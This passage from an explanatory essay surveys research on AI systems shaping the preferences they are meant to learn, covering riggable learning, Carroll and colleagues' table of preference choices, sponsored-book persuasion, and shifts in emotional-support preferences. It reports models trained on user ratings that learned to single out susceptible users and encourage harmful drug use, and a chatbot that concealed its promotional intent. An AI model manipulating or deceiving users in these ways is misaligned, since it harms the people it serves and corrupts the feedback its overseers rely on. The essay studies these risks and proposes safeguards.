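The designer still has to choose the default. In the grid, the mother's answer counted only because the default policy was to walk to her. If the system never mentions liposuction by default, the person may never form a view, but if the default includes a description, whoever writes it may settle her preference. With the circular record, the method would stop the system from steering her, but she might well have given the same three answers without its influence, in which case the tie would remain.

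Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires designers to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants the person to be able to correct the system at any time, because the system may be able to lead her to the correction that suits it.

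### Preferences that change along the way

Carroll and colleagues model the changes in the person directly. At each step she has a cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change her state as well as the world. A policy influences her if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of the states she will pass through. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have.

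They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | The system has a free hand to change her |
| Those she has at the start | She can't change her mind, and the system may still change her |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
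| Those she has at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | The system may still influence her, and is less capable |
| One set that the designer selects | The designer has to justify the selection |
| All those she could reach, each of which must rank the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

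The first answer fails in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. The system scores −100 for the first theory it shows him and 100 for each later one, so its total score is positive from the third theory on.

Serving only a person's initial preferences doesn't stop a system from influencing that person either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he comes to hate the life this leads to. The system still encourages him to write, because only his original ambition counts.

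They conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. If the system can use lotteries, the circular record is a milder case than Bob's, because even the last rule in the table permits the even lottery.

### Measured effects on people

Both papers rely on toy examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In therapy conversations, the models learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would rate it highly. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that this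 kind of training can produce manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how real users would respond.

More recent studies measure the effect on real people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Adding a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning did not significantly lower this share, which was still 55.5%. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and very few could say which books it had promoted.

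Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points, but most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot created real conviction. People probably had no firm ranking of hundreds of unfamiliar books, so the experiment resembles a tie, where the system can steer the choice and the person will still stand by it.

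AI systems can also change preferences without being instructed to persuade. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

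In a second study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of the change came from people who discussed personal matters or chose their own topics, rather than from those who discussed impersonal topics. Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to. The change may also be ordinary learning, since people in the shorter study found the AI more supportive than they had expected. A system that keeps updating its record of a person's preferences would treat the new preference as her own, whether it came from ordinary learning or from the AI's influence.

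An AI can also influence people by shaping which ideas they consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated writing assistant went from coming up with their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's.

### What each approach gives the system a reason to do

Fixing the questions in advance also protects the person from the system, provided the designer also fixes the list of candidates and the rule before the system can learn which result would be easiest to deliver. But the person then can't change her mind, which is also a problem when only initial preferences count. She could have the right to reopen the matter, but the system might then prompt her to use it when that is convenient for the system.

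Designers could also have one system ask the questions and another act on the answers. Armstrong and colleagues point out that learning and acting are usually separate stages, and that the problems they describe arise when one agent does both at once. A system that only asks gains nothing if she picks the holiday that is easiest to book. But it still has to describe the options, and if its designers reward it for getting clear answers, it earns more reward by pushing her towards a clear answer, whichever one it is. The acting system can also change her preferences later through what it does.

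Maximin gives a system that can influence the list of candidates a strong reason to shorten it, because removing a candidate never lowers an option's worst value and often raises it. Among single options, the best guarantee rises from 0.4 to 0.5 if the system talks her out of BCA, and to 1 if only ABC is left. The system also has a reason not to ask about D, because her answer might show that u5 belongs on the list, which would lower the guarantee to 0. Unanimity creates a similar incentive if the system may act only where the candidates agree, because agreement is easier with fewer candidates. The designer can remove these incentives by testing every option against all the candidates the person could have reached, including those the system has talked her out of. This is close to the last rule in Carroll and colleagues' table, and it can be just as restrictive.

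A weighted sum is safer if the weights are probabilities and the system updates them correctly. Its present probabilities then equal the average of its later ones over the answers she might give, so it can't expect to shift them in a chosen direction. If it knows that a leading question would make her name ABC whatever she prefers, her answer gives it no evidence about her preference, and the weights stay at one third each. The same holds for Borda scores that use these weights. But if she forms her preference by answering, a leading question can make ABC the ranking she actually prefers.

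Deference has the same weakness. In the off-switch game, the plan's value to the human is fixed before the robot proposes it. A system that can change what she values could propose A, shift her values to u1 and then receive her sincere approval.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm,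 and they allow that some people may simply like to defer. Still, a system that treats approval as proof that it has respected someone's preferences could be wrong in just the cases where it has influenced them most.

### Which influence is acceptable

A system that talks to people can't avoid influencing them. If it tells someone about liposuction, it has to choose some description, and even a dry list of risks and benefits has an order. Kanwal and Tran regard influence as natural, and consider the last of Carroll and colleagues' rules too cautious. They would have the system serve the person's wellbeing within five limits:

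- It may change her preferences only so much, and only so fast, compared with a baseline such as the effect of a human tutor.
- It must not add to the factual errors that shape her preferences.
- She should endorse the result afterwards.
- It should not deepen conflicts between her immediate wants and her lasting values.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The first limit restricts the total change over time:

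Σ over t of d(her expected preferences at t with the system, and with the baseline) ≤ B

Here d is a measure of distance and B is the permitted total. This limit could prevent a system from transforming someone's character, but it does little about ties, where a change too small to breach any reasonable limit decides the outcome. The second limit doesn't help in the liposuction case if neither description contains a false statement. The third is weak too, since most of the people who kept a promoted book stood by it, and Bob would endorse his conspiracy theories. Keeping her options open is the most useful of the five for a tie, because it limits the damage if the system has steered her without anyone noticing.

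Some researchers would influence people's answers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to compare sequences of moves in a driving task by a particular standard. In another experiment, they changed only the question. Both methods could bring answers closer to the model of choice that the learning algorithm assumed. The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That distinction is clear in a task with a fixed scoring system, but much less clear when a person forms her preference as she answers.

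*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether a system should follow a change in someone's moral judgements depends on what caused it. The system should follow a change that reflects a better-formed view, but perhaps not one that happened because the person stopped considering all the information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations, whose values also shift for reasons unrelated to AI.

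For a single person, the system can check whether it caused her answer by estimating how easily it could have produced the opposite one. If one description of liposuction would make her oppose it and another would make her favor it, the system can show her both and explain that people react differently to them. If her view still depends on which she reads first, the system shouldn't record a preference yet.
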